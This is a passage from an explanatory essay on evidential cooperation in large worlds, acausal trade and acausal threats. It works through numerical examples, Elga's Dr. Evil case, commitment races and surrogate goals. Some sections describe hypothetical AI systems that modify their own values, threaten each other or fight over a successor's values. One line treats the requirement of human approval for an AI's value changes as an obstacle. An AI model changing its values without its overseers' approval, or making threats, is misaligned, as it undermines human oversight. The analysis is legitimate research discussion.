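Checking also becomes harder as more people come between a helper and the reward. In one of Oesterheld's games, six players sit in a circle, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next. If they play repeatedly and see what the player before them did, they can all cooperate by copying that player's last move. But a favour has to pass through the five other players before it returns to the giver. If each of them passes it on 90% of the time, it returns about 59% of the time, for an expected $2.95 in exchange for the $2 given up. At 80%, it returns about a third of the time, and the expected return falls to $1.64. With ECL, the length of the circle doesn't matter, since a player needs only enough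 influence on the one person who can give to them.

To cheat in acausal trade, the suffering reducer would have to make the art lover wrongly predict that she will help him. Her chance of success depends on how often he expects help from agents who won't give it. If he expects it from 60% of them, a cheat gets most of what an honest partner gets, and the art lover has good reason to improve his model of her or stop trading. He can't solve the problem by inspecting her work later.

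Under ECL, no one observes her work, but its quality matters. Suppose she gives up 1 unit to do the job properly, which produces 100 units of art, or 0.2 to make a token effort, which produces 10. The art lover faces the same options. If they had a deal and he couldn't inspect her work, she would save 0.8 by making a token effort and still receive her 100 units. Under ECL, her token effort is evidence that he makes one too, which would bring her 10 units instead of 100. Doing the job properly is worthwhile if it raises the probability that he does the same by at least 0.9 percentage points. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to time spent worrying about how others might cheat, since similar agents will be wasting their time on the same worry.

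Oesterheld explains why an agent can't cheat by turning herself into someone who always does the opposite of what others do, hoping to keep her resources while everyone else helps. She would have to find out what the others do before she could do the opposite, and she would be committing herself to help whenever they refuse. If they reason as she does, they are making the same change to themselves. She also can't become such an agent and then simply refuse, because refusing wouldn't make the others help, just as someone who commits to saying the hundredth digit of π can't make that digit a six by saying "six".

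### Simulators who can only take a sample

The 2026 discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* included a worry about free riding. Traders who can simulate only a sample of civilisations would base their trades on the sample's statistics, so a civilisation could receive help from traders who had never simulated it while giving none itself. If many civilisations did this, trade might collapse.

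A reply pointed out that a universe with more civilisations also has more simulators. If every civilisation simulates a million others, then on average a million others simulate each one. Traders could use the rule described earlier, helping only simulated civilisations that are generous to their own simulations. A free rider would lose the help of everyone who had simulated it. Even if only one civilisation in 100,000 ran simulations, an average of ten would simulate each civilisation. If they chose which civilisations to simulate at random, the chance that none of them simulated a particular one would be about one in 22,000.

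The remedy deals with free riding if traders reward individuals instead of averages, but it requires much more computation. To check whether a civilisation is generous to the million it simulates, a trader has to simulate those too. For a whole sample, that means simulating a trillion civilisations at the second level, and more if each of those must also be shown to be generous. The three-player program game had the same difficulty on a small scale. Traders would need some shortcut, such as judging a civilisation by its general policy.

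The reply also suggested that when a simulated civilisation runs its own simulations, the trader could insert a simulation of the trader's universe among them. Each side would then have a model of the other. However, the trader decides what to insert, so the simulated civilisation could not independently check that the model was accurate.

### Which agents could do it

People already make moral deals, and Oesterheld thinks they can also practise ECL. He doesn't expect them to work out what the agents they would be cooperating with want on every issue. Jim's 2023 essay *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* quotes his admission that it seems impractical to decide how to vote on abortion, mass surveillance or marijuana legalisation by considering what those agents want. Oesterheld instead recommends broad policies that many value systems would welcome, such as promoting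 ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants to ensure that our descendants, who will be better at finding out what others want, cooperate in this way.

Acausal trade, which most writers discuss only for superintelligent AIs, demands predictive skill that Christiano doubted people had even in the wormhole game.

Christopher King disagrees in *Acausal Now*, a blog post arguing that, with the right institutions, humans could bargain with aliens at about our own level of technology. His simplest scheme uses impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a good deed. Suppose some aliens like giant cubes. People could build cubes now and sell the certificates to investors, who would buy them in the hope that aliens will pay for them once we make contact. The price would reflect the market's prediction of what aliens want and how likely we are to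 meet them. If we meet many kinds of alien, only one kind has to want the certificates enough to buy them.

That scheme requires eventual contact, so it couldn't help the suffering reducer, who will never meet the art lover. For agents who never meet, King proposes replacing simulations with fiction. An author on Earth writes about aliens who have their own accurate story about Earth. Alien fans of Earth want giant cubes on Earth, and human fans of the aliens want a spectacular space battle in the aliens' world. The author arranges a swap, and the real author and the author in the story record it in their ledgers.

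A commenter objected that this was just fiction, since the aliens are only as clever as the author makes them and the author can cancel the deal without consequences. King answered that the objection would apply to acausal trade in general, since anyone can "predict" that a distant partner will do wonderful things. But a prediction is useful for trade only if it would have been different had the partner chosen differently. An author's aliens agree to the battle because the author wants one, whatever real aliens would do. King admits there may be little to gain from aliens and presents the idea mainly as practice in unusual forms of cooperation.

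The commenter could imagine trading with humans who had travelled beyond the cosmological horizon, the distance past which no signal can reach us. We share a history with them, which would give us grounds for predicting their actions. This is a much narrower possibility than trade with aliens, and it depends on the traders being similar.

A superintelligence should be better than we are at predicting trading partners. Its advantage in ECL is less clear. It could identify other agents' values more accurately and serve those values with fewer resources, but it might also work out what the agents will choose and so lose its influence over their choices. Updateless reasoning would help it avoid this loss, as it does on the ladder.

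Neither humans nor superintelligences can directly test how strong an acausal influence is. Suppose the suffering reducer considers publicly committing to help, but decides against it because she concludes that it would make agents like the art lover less likely to cooperate. The art lover, reasoning separately, would have responded well. Both lose, and neither discovers the mistake because neither sees what would have happened if she had committed. Two capable reasoners could agree on every fact they can check and still disagree about the strength of an acausal influence.

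### If correlated agents mostly share one's values

The most serious objection to ECL is DiGiovanni's argument that the agents whose choices are linked to ours may mostly want what we want. Jim had made a similar argument while fully accepting that people should, in theory, practise ECL. Jim's essay appeared with a warning that it might no longer reflect Jim's views and that DiGiovanni had made the case better.

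Jim thinks that accepting the same decision theory isn't enough to link two agents' choices. They must also process evidence in similar ways and have received compatible evidence, or they may reach different conclusions about whether they are linked. Jim considers these requirements very demanding. A person's response to an argument can depend on their mood or on who presents it, so even two versions of the same person on different days might not choose alike.

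When two agents do meet these conditions, Jim expects a common origin to be the usual explanation, as it is when two animals look and behave the same. If Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, her choice is more likely to match that of Alice before lunch than that of a random cooperator from another part of the universe. But shared genes, experiences or mental architecture also shape what people value. If these link Alice's choices to another agent's, that agent probably shares many of her values, and the two have little to trade.

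In the running case, if the world is large and has equal numbers of art lovers and suffering reducers, she should help unless this effect is so strong that she has at least 100 times as much influence on a typical suffering reducer as on a typical art lover. If she has the same influence on every correlated agent, she should help as long as fewer than about 99% of them share her values.

When cooperation yields smaller gains, a smaller imbalance in an agent's influence is enough to make it not worthwhile. If each art lover could provide only 3 units for each unit given up, she should stop helping once her influence on other art lovers was three times her influence on suffering reducers. If she were equally correlated with all the agents, this would happen once three quarters of them shared her values. DiGiovanni's objection is therefore strongest against ordinary compromises and weakest against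 rare opportunities to help others a great deal while giving up almost nothing.

Jim mentions that the gains could be large even if very few correlated agents have different values, provided the total number of agents is enormous. But a larger population adds agents to both sides of the ratio.

Oesterheld answers the general worry with the earlier point that a decision theory doesn't determine an agent's values. He expects some connection between values and ways of deciding, but doubts it is strong enough to matter much.

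This shows that correlated agents can have different values, but not how many do. Jim's lunch example doesn't settle that either, because a large universe may contain far more strangers than near copies, and many weak correlations can outweigh a few strong ones. For simplicity, Jim also treats two choices as either correlated or not, which excludes the weak correlations that ECL relies on. Still, neither side has estimated the ratio of strangers to near copies.

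Jim adds that even if some correlated agents have different values, they may be an unusual group, because only certain histories lead an agent to decide as Alice does. Oesterheld's guesses about what cooperators in general value, based on evolution and culture, might then be wrong about the agents who matter to her. To learn what those agents value, she might have to simulate their histories in such detail that she would use more resources than she would gain from trade. Jim thinks that if she guesses instead, she is more likely to waste her resources than to gain from trade.

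In ECL, the agents she helps don't have to be the ones who help her. But if she often misjudges what distant agents want, she should expect similar agents to misjudge what she wants just as often. If only one in ten of them gets it right, each extra cooperator brings her 10 units on average instead of 100. If she has an influence of 0.5 on each suffering reducer, and there are as many suffering reducers as art lovers, she would then need an influence of more than 0.05 on each art lover, compared with 0.005 before.

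### If agents disagree about what cooperating means

Agents with different options may also disagree about what counts as cooperating. Suppose a distant agent can pay $1 to give us $10, and we can send it any sum we like. We don't know how much we should send to make it most likely to pay. Suppose it can also give us $1 for free. We might treat that dollar as the baseline for judging its generosity, while it treats giving us nothing as the baseline. We would then disagree about how generous each side was being, even if we reasoned in the same way.

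People often solve such problems by looking for an option that stands out, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Oesterheld describes twenty players who do best if exactly five of them reply to a letter. Each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If every player decides before looking to reply only if their number is between 1 and 5, exactly five will reply without any communication. They can all settle on those numbers because they are a more obvious choice than, say, 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12. But many Schelling points depend on shared customs. Someone who meets a member of an unknown society in a narrow alley can't tell which side to pass on, and distant civilisations have no common customs.

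Finnveden looks for a joint policy that agents in unequal positions could each find independently. The policy should be fair and leave no agent worse off according to its own beliefs. It should also either stand out or still work if agents calculate slightly different versions of it. To find such a policy, an agent has to estimate how much influence the others think they have on it and on each other. That requires a lot of knowledge about agents nobody has observed, though much less than predicting any particular agent's choice would.

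Proponents of ECL hope the general commitment to serve everyone's values, described earlier, will let agents skip most of these calculations. They accept that confusion about options reduces the gains and the number of possible partners, but don't think it reduces them enough to make ECL irrelevant.

One critic doubts that the commitment is equally natural for everyone, or that people could make it at all. Someone who intends to help others later may not follow through. They could make it more likely by, for example, joining communities with different values, but this might fall well short of the full commitment. It could also permanently change their values because of an argument they may later reject. People, unlike ideal agents, can't agree to change back if the argument turns out to be mistaken.

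This objection affects one side of the ratio more than the other. Other suffering reducers have similar goals, so they will probably understand cooperation much as she does and make the same sacrifice. Art lovers are more likely to interpret cooperation differently and do something that doesn't help her. If there are equal numbers of both, and she has an influence of 0.01 on each art lover and 0.5 on each suffering reducer, she gains from helping only if more than half of the extra cooperation from art lovers relieves suffering.

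## Threats and the cost of being wrong

The suffering reducer cares about suffering in places she will never see, which is the only reason a distant art lover can help her. The same concern lets a distant agent hurt her. Suppose a faraway paperclip maker wants her to spend her resources on paperclips. It could adopt a policy of creating suffering where it lives if it predicts she will refuse, and none if it predicts she will comply.

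### What a threat needs

A threat between agents who can't interact needs a target who cares about something the threatener can damage, a prediction of how that target will respond, and a penalty that depends on the prediction. Acausal trade needs the same things, with a reward in place of the penalty. The target also has to suspect that the threat exists, because no message will reach her and a policy she has never thought of can't influence her.

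Suppose that yielding transfers 10 units from her to the paperclip maker. If she refuses, the paperclip maker carries out the threat, so it loses 1 unit and she loses 50. If she takes the threat as given, she should yield, since losing 10 units is better than losing 50.

But the paperclip maker first has to decide whether to threaten her. If it thinks she will yield with probability p, its expected gain is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it is sure she would never yield, it would expect to lose 1 unit by threatening her, so it leaves her alone. She then loses nothing, while an agent who always yields loses 10.

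Always refusing works better against threateners who predict well. Suppose the paperclip maker threatens whenever it predicts that its target will yield, and predicts correctly with probability r. An agent who always refuses loses 50(1 − r) on average, because the paperclip maker sometimes threatens it by mistake. An agent who always yields loses 10r on average. Refusing is better when r is above 5/6. At 90% accuracy, the refuser loses 5 and the yielder loses 9, but at 70% the refuser loses 15 and the yielder loses 7.

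The suffering reducer also has reason to doubt that the paperclip maker would carry out the threat. Once she has refused, it would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by creating the suffering. As with the art lover's promise of help, she can't inspect the paperclip maker's policy, so she has to judge whether agents like it keep to such policies.

### Dr. Evil's duplicate

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, describes a threat that works through a copy of its target. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force writes to him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil. The force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the force never lies.

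Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender if he fears torture more than he wants to carry out his plan. To support the equal odds, Elga imagines that while a man named Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake with the same memories. Let a be the probability that someone who wakes with these memories should give to being Al. Since the coin doesn't affect the duplication, "heads and I am Al" has probability 0.1a, and "tails and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − a).

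If he now learns that one of those two statements is true, Elga argues that he should still give heads a probability of 10%. The reason is easier to see if the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Someone would wake up with these memories either way, so waking up gives him no evidence about the coin. For heads to stay at 10%, 0.1a must be one ninth of 0.9(1 − a), so a must be one half.

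An obvious objection is that a person who remembers being Al should trust those memories and take waking up as a sign of heads. Elga replies that the memories can't show whether the person is Al, because the duplicate has them too. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) rejects the underlying principle that people should divide their confidence equally between such possibilities. Weatherson thinks such principles usually treat uncertainty as if it were a risk with known odds, and tend to lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

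If Elga is right, this kind of threat works even on a selfish causal reasoner. The suffering reducer had a causal reason to help when she thought she might be the art lover's simulation, but only because she cared about suffering in the real world. Dr. Evil has a causal reason to give in even if he cares only about himself, because he may be the one the force tortures.

Elga dislikes one consequence of this reasoning, which is that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each having the same experiences as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. With 200 of them, the chance that he was the force's duplicate would be only 1 in 202. The force could respond by making thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could then make millions of brains.

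Dr. Evil has a defence that requires less sacrifice if he can resolve in advance to ignore such letters. If the force could foresee that he would keep this resolution, it would have no reason to make a duplicate. The force has an advantage over the paperclip maker because it can send Dr. Evil a letter that he knows is true.

### Racing to commit

Resolving never to yield protects a target only if threateners take that resolve into account before making their own commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

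In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who judge acts only by their expected consequences can get into races of this kind. Such agents are "bullies" because they make threats whenever threats benefit them, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats whenever giving in has better consequences, regardless of how the threat arose. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. "Before" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other's commitments, which need not match the order in time, so distant agents who predict each other could race too.

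Suppose the paperclip maker commits to its threat before studying the suffering reducer, knowing only that 30% of agents in her position yield. It expects to gain 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 units, so the threat looks worthwhile. But if she has meanwhile committed never to yield, it loses 1 unit and she loses 50.

A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) thought that smart agents would solve the problem of threats by adopting policies that make it irrational to threaten them. A reply pointed out that a threatener might already have committed to its threat because it expected its target to use a different policy. Showing that the threat was a mistake doesn't undo the commitment.

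Attempts to deter threats can also cause conflict. *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other considers it bullying to demand more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most that each side could hope for. When they meet years later, their commitments oblige them to fight. Both would have benefited from thinking longer before committing, but each had an incentive to commit early. Kokotajlo thinks this might be a big problem, especially if acausal trade is real.

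One possible defence is to commit before studying other agents, so that their commitments can't influence one's own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the solution might prevent disaster when two sides' demands overlap slightly.

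### Why ECL has no use for threats

A threatener makes its behaviour depend on what it predicts the target will do. In ECL, the suffering reducer's choice doesn't depend on any partner's response, so she can't withhold anything from a particular agent or punish it. Oesterheld contrasts this with ordinary cooperation, in which agents can motivate each other by committing to reward cooperation and punish defection.

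The compromise ECL recommends also excludes threats. If the weighted sum counts both sides' units equally, moving 10 units from one agent to another doesn't change the sum, and carrying out the threat reduces it by 51.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each agent in a perfectly correlated group considers threatening one other member, and each is the target of one such threat. Preparing a threat would leave an agent 0.5 units worse off.

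| What all the agents do | Result for each agent |
|---|---|
| Make no threats | 0 |
| Threaten, and yield when threatened | 10 − 10 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Threaten, and refuse when threatened | −1 − 50 − 0.5 = −51.5 |

No agent can be the only one to threaten, just as no player in the donation game can be the only one to defect, so the agents all do best by making no threats.

This reasoning gives the paperclip maker no reason to refrain from making threats if its choices are unrelated to those of anyone who might threaten it. Even correlated agents may have reason to make threats if they are correlated mostly with agents who share their values. In the earlier world of a million suffering reducers and a million art lovers, the suffering reducer has an influence of 0.5 on each agent of her own kind and 0.01 on each art lover. Suppose that each agent could threaten one agent of the other kind, and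 that all targets yield. If she decides to threaten, she should expect 500,000 more suffering reducers to do the same, for a gain of 5 million units, and 10,000 more art lovers to threaten suffering reducers, for a loss of 100,000. After also subtracting 0.5 units for each extra threat by her own side, she still expects a large net gain.

Under these assumptions, she has reason to hold back only if her influence on art lovers is at least 95% of her influence on suffering reducers. Helping required only 1%, because help creates 100 units for each unit given up, while a successful threat only moves units from one side to the other. DiGiovanni's objection that correlated agents mostly share one's values therefore weakens ECL's protection against threats even more than it weakens the case for helping. If the objection is right, a reputation for refusing to give in to threats may protect agents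 better than correlation does.

### Threats hidden in the baseline

Threats could also affect ECL through the terms of the compromise. The Nash bargaining solution measures gains from a no-deal baseline, the disagreement point. In Treutlein's model, the natural choice is the outcome in which every agent simply pursues its own values. But in John Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining, each side chooses what it will do if talks fail, to improve the terms it gets if they succeed.

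Treutlein gives an example with two players, here called Ada and Ben. Each gets 4 if they cooperate and 3 if they pursue their own interests. Ben also has a harmful option that would reduce his payoff by 1 and Ada's by 6. If he could commit to using it whenever they failed to agree, the disagreement point would become −3 for Ada and 2 for Ben.

| Disagreement point | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
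| Each pursues their own interests (3, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| Ben uses the harmful option (−3, 2) | 2.5 | 4.75 |

The threat leaves Ada with less than the 3 she would have had if neither had thought of bargaining, and Ben never has to use the harmful option.

Treutlein proves that this kind of bargain can still be a dependency equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice has the best expected result under some consistent set of beliefs about how the players' choices are linked. Evidential reasoning alone therefore doesn't rule out a compromise that reflects threats. Treutlein still thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, because ECL involves no explicit threats and rational agents should arguably refuse to reward coercion. Treutlein leaves the question open, though, because ECL doesn't involve explicit bargaining either, yet bargaining theory still seems relevant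 to it.

Using the outcome without cooperation as the baseline has its own problem, because agents can harm others without threatening them. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues their own interests. The two players who get 5 can work together to get 8 each, but this reduces the third player's payoff to 5. No agreement among all three can give the pair 8 each and the third player 15, so the pair will abandon any agreement that guarantees the third player's original payoff. Treutlein suggests a baseline that allows for such alliances but excludes outright threats. Each agent's baseline would be the best it could achieve alone if the others formed whichever alliances were worst for it, with each alliance using its members' resources efficiently for their own values.

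The choice of baseline also affects what counts as a threat. Suppose the art lover relieves suffering only if he predicts that the suffering reducer will build art. He is offering a trade if he would otherwise have done nothing about the suffering, but threatening to withhold help if he would have relieved it anyway. Agents who disagree about what would normally happen may therefore disagree about which offers to refuse.

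### Is it dangerous to think about acausal trade?

An agent who practises ECL may also practise acausal trade, and ECL doesn't protect them from threats there. If the suffering reducer responds to predicted rewards, the paperclip maker may expect her to respond to predicted penalties too. Some people therefore worry that merely thinking about acausal trade could expose them to threats.

Critch believes that no powerful dangerous information about acausal trade survives clear and careful reasoning. Several people told Critch that the subject had harmed the mental health of people they knew. Critch blames the usual presentation of the subject, which gives too much attention to the worst possible trades. Critch also expects civilisations to prefer norms that give everyone time to work out what they endorse.

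Threats may make acausal trade too risky for most civilisations. A participant in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* raised this as a possible objection to their own view that such trade is likely, but found it hard to believe that threats would deter everyone. For example, suppose that being open to trade brings a civilisation an average gain of 5 units but gives it a chance t of facing a threat it would otherwise avoid. If it yields to threats and loses 10 units each time, it should stay out when t is above 50%. If it refuses and the threatener carries out a penalty of 50 units, it should stay out when t is above 10%.

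These two positions are compatible. Critch is mainly reassuring people who think about acausal trade today, and the requirements for a threat support that reassurance. A person who can't model a distant threatener in any detail has little reason to believe in one particular threat rather than countless others with conflicting demands. The threatener has little to gain from threatening someone who is unlikely to respond. But this doesn't show that advanced agents who can predict each other well would be safe, and Critch's results about programs like FairBot don't show that agents will avoid incompatible commitments.

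### Making threats less destructive

Agents that can't prevent threats may still be able to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. One example is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

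Suppose the suffering reducer builds a successor that also dislikes purple squares, which are harmless. The paperclip maker can now threaten to make purple squares instead of threatening to cause suffering. To make the new threat attractive, suppose the paperclip maker loses 0.9 units if it makes the squares and 1 unit if it causes suffering. Suppose also that the successor yields to either threat 80% of the time.

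| Threat | Paperclip maker's average gain | Suffering reducer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cause suffering | 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Make purple squares | 8 − 0.18 = 7.82 | 8 |

Measured by their original values, the suffering reducer and the paperclip maker both do better with the new threat, but the suffering reducer still loses 8 units to extortion. The successor must also yield to the new threat as often as to the old one. If it ignored threats about purple squares, the paperclip maker would go back to threatening to cause suffering.

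DiGiovanni gives another example, renegotiation, in a 2026 agenda on the subject for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, they will fight for control without the device. Both would then avoid the worst outcome without having to agree on a fair division.

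Each side may still worry that the other will demand more once failure becomes less damaging. The two sides might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fail to agree on one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents who choose programs that respond to each other. It identifies conditions under which each agent would willingly adopt a safe Pareto improvement that leaves it no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the paperclip example, this would limit the suffering reducer's loss to 10 units instead of 50.

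The result requires agents to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. Agents that can never interact would have to predict those responses instead, so the protection is probably weakest for the kind of threat discussed here. Timing may also be a problem, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni warns that developers could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal by forbidding it to change its values without human approval, even when it can't reach any humans.

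### What mistakes would cost

If ECL is mistaken, the suffering reducer has spent resources on values she doesn't hold. In the running case, the loss is mild, since she gives up 1 unit and the world gains some art. The loss could be much worse if she finds the values she promoted abhorrent. Correlated agents can want terrible things, as in the game for sadists, and promoting such values could increase the suffering she wants to prevent.

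In the earlier wager over decision theories, a 1.7% chance that evidential reasoning is right was enough to justify helping, because she stood to gain 60 units on average for the 1 she gave up. If the society she builds also causes 20 units of suffering, she loses 21 units instead of 1, and the chance has to be above 21/60, or 35%. So a small chance can justify help that is harmless and requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't justify serving every value system that might have cooperators.

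Mistakes in acausal trade could do more harm than mistakes in ECL. If the art lover doesn't exist or never acts on his predictions, she wastes 1 unit, as with ECL. But if she becomes predictably responsive to distant agents, threateners can exploit her, and she could lose far more than she meant to give up in trade. She probably wouldn't find out in either case.

If the other party to a deal breaks their promise, she can often see this and then stop or renegotiate. Suppose she faces the same choice ten times and her reason for helping is mistaken every time. If she discovers after the first round that her partner has cheated, and stops, she loses 1 unit. If she helps because of a mistaken belief in ECL, she loses 10, since nothing ever corrects the belief. If she yields to a threat each time, she loses 100. Deals can still go badly wrong if their effects are irreversible or fall on people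 who never agreed to them.

The suffering reducer would lose less from a mistake about ECL if she looked for projects that her own values also support. Oesterheld points out that agents who disagree about the best future often agree about which futures to avoid, such as those with war, premature death or extinction. For this reason, he thinks work on making failures of advanced AI less harmful is worth investigating, though unlikely to be a top priority because concrete progress has proved difficult. If the suffering reducer helped to prevent a war that would have caused great suffering, she would have achieved something by her own standards even if no distant agent ever promoted her values.
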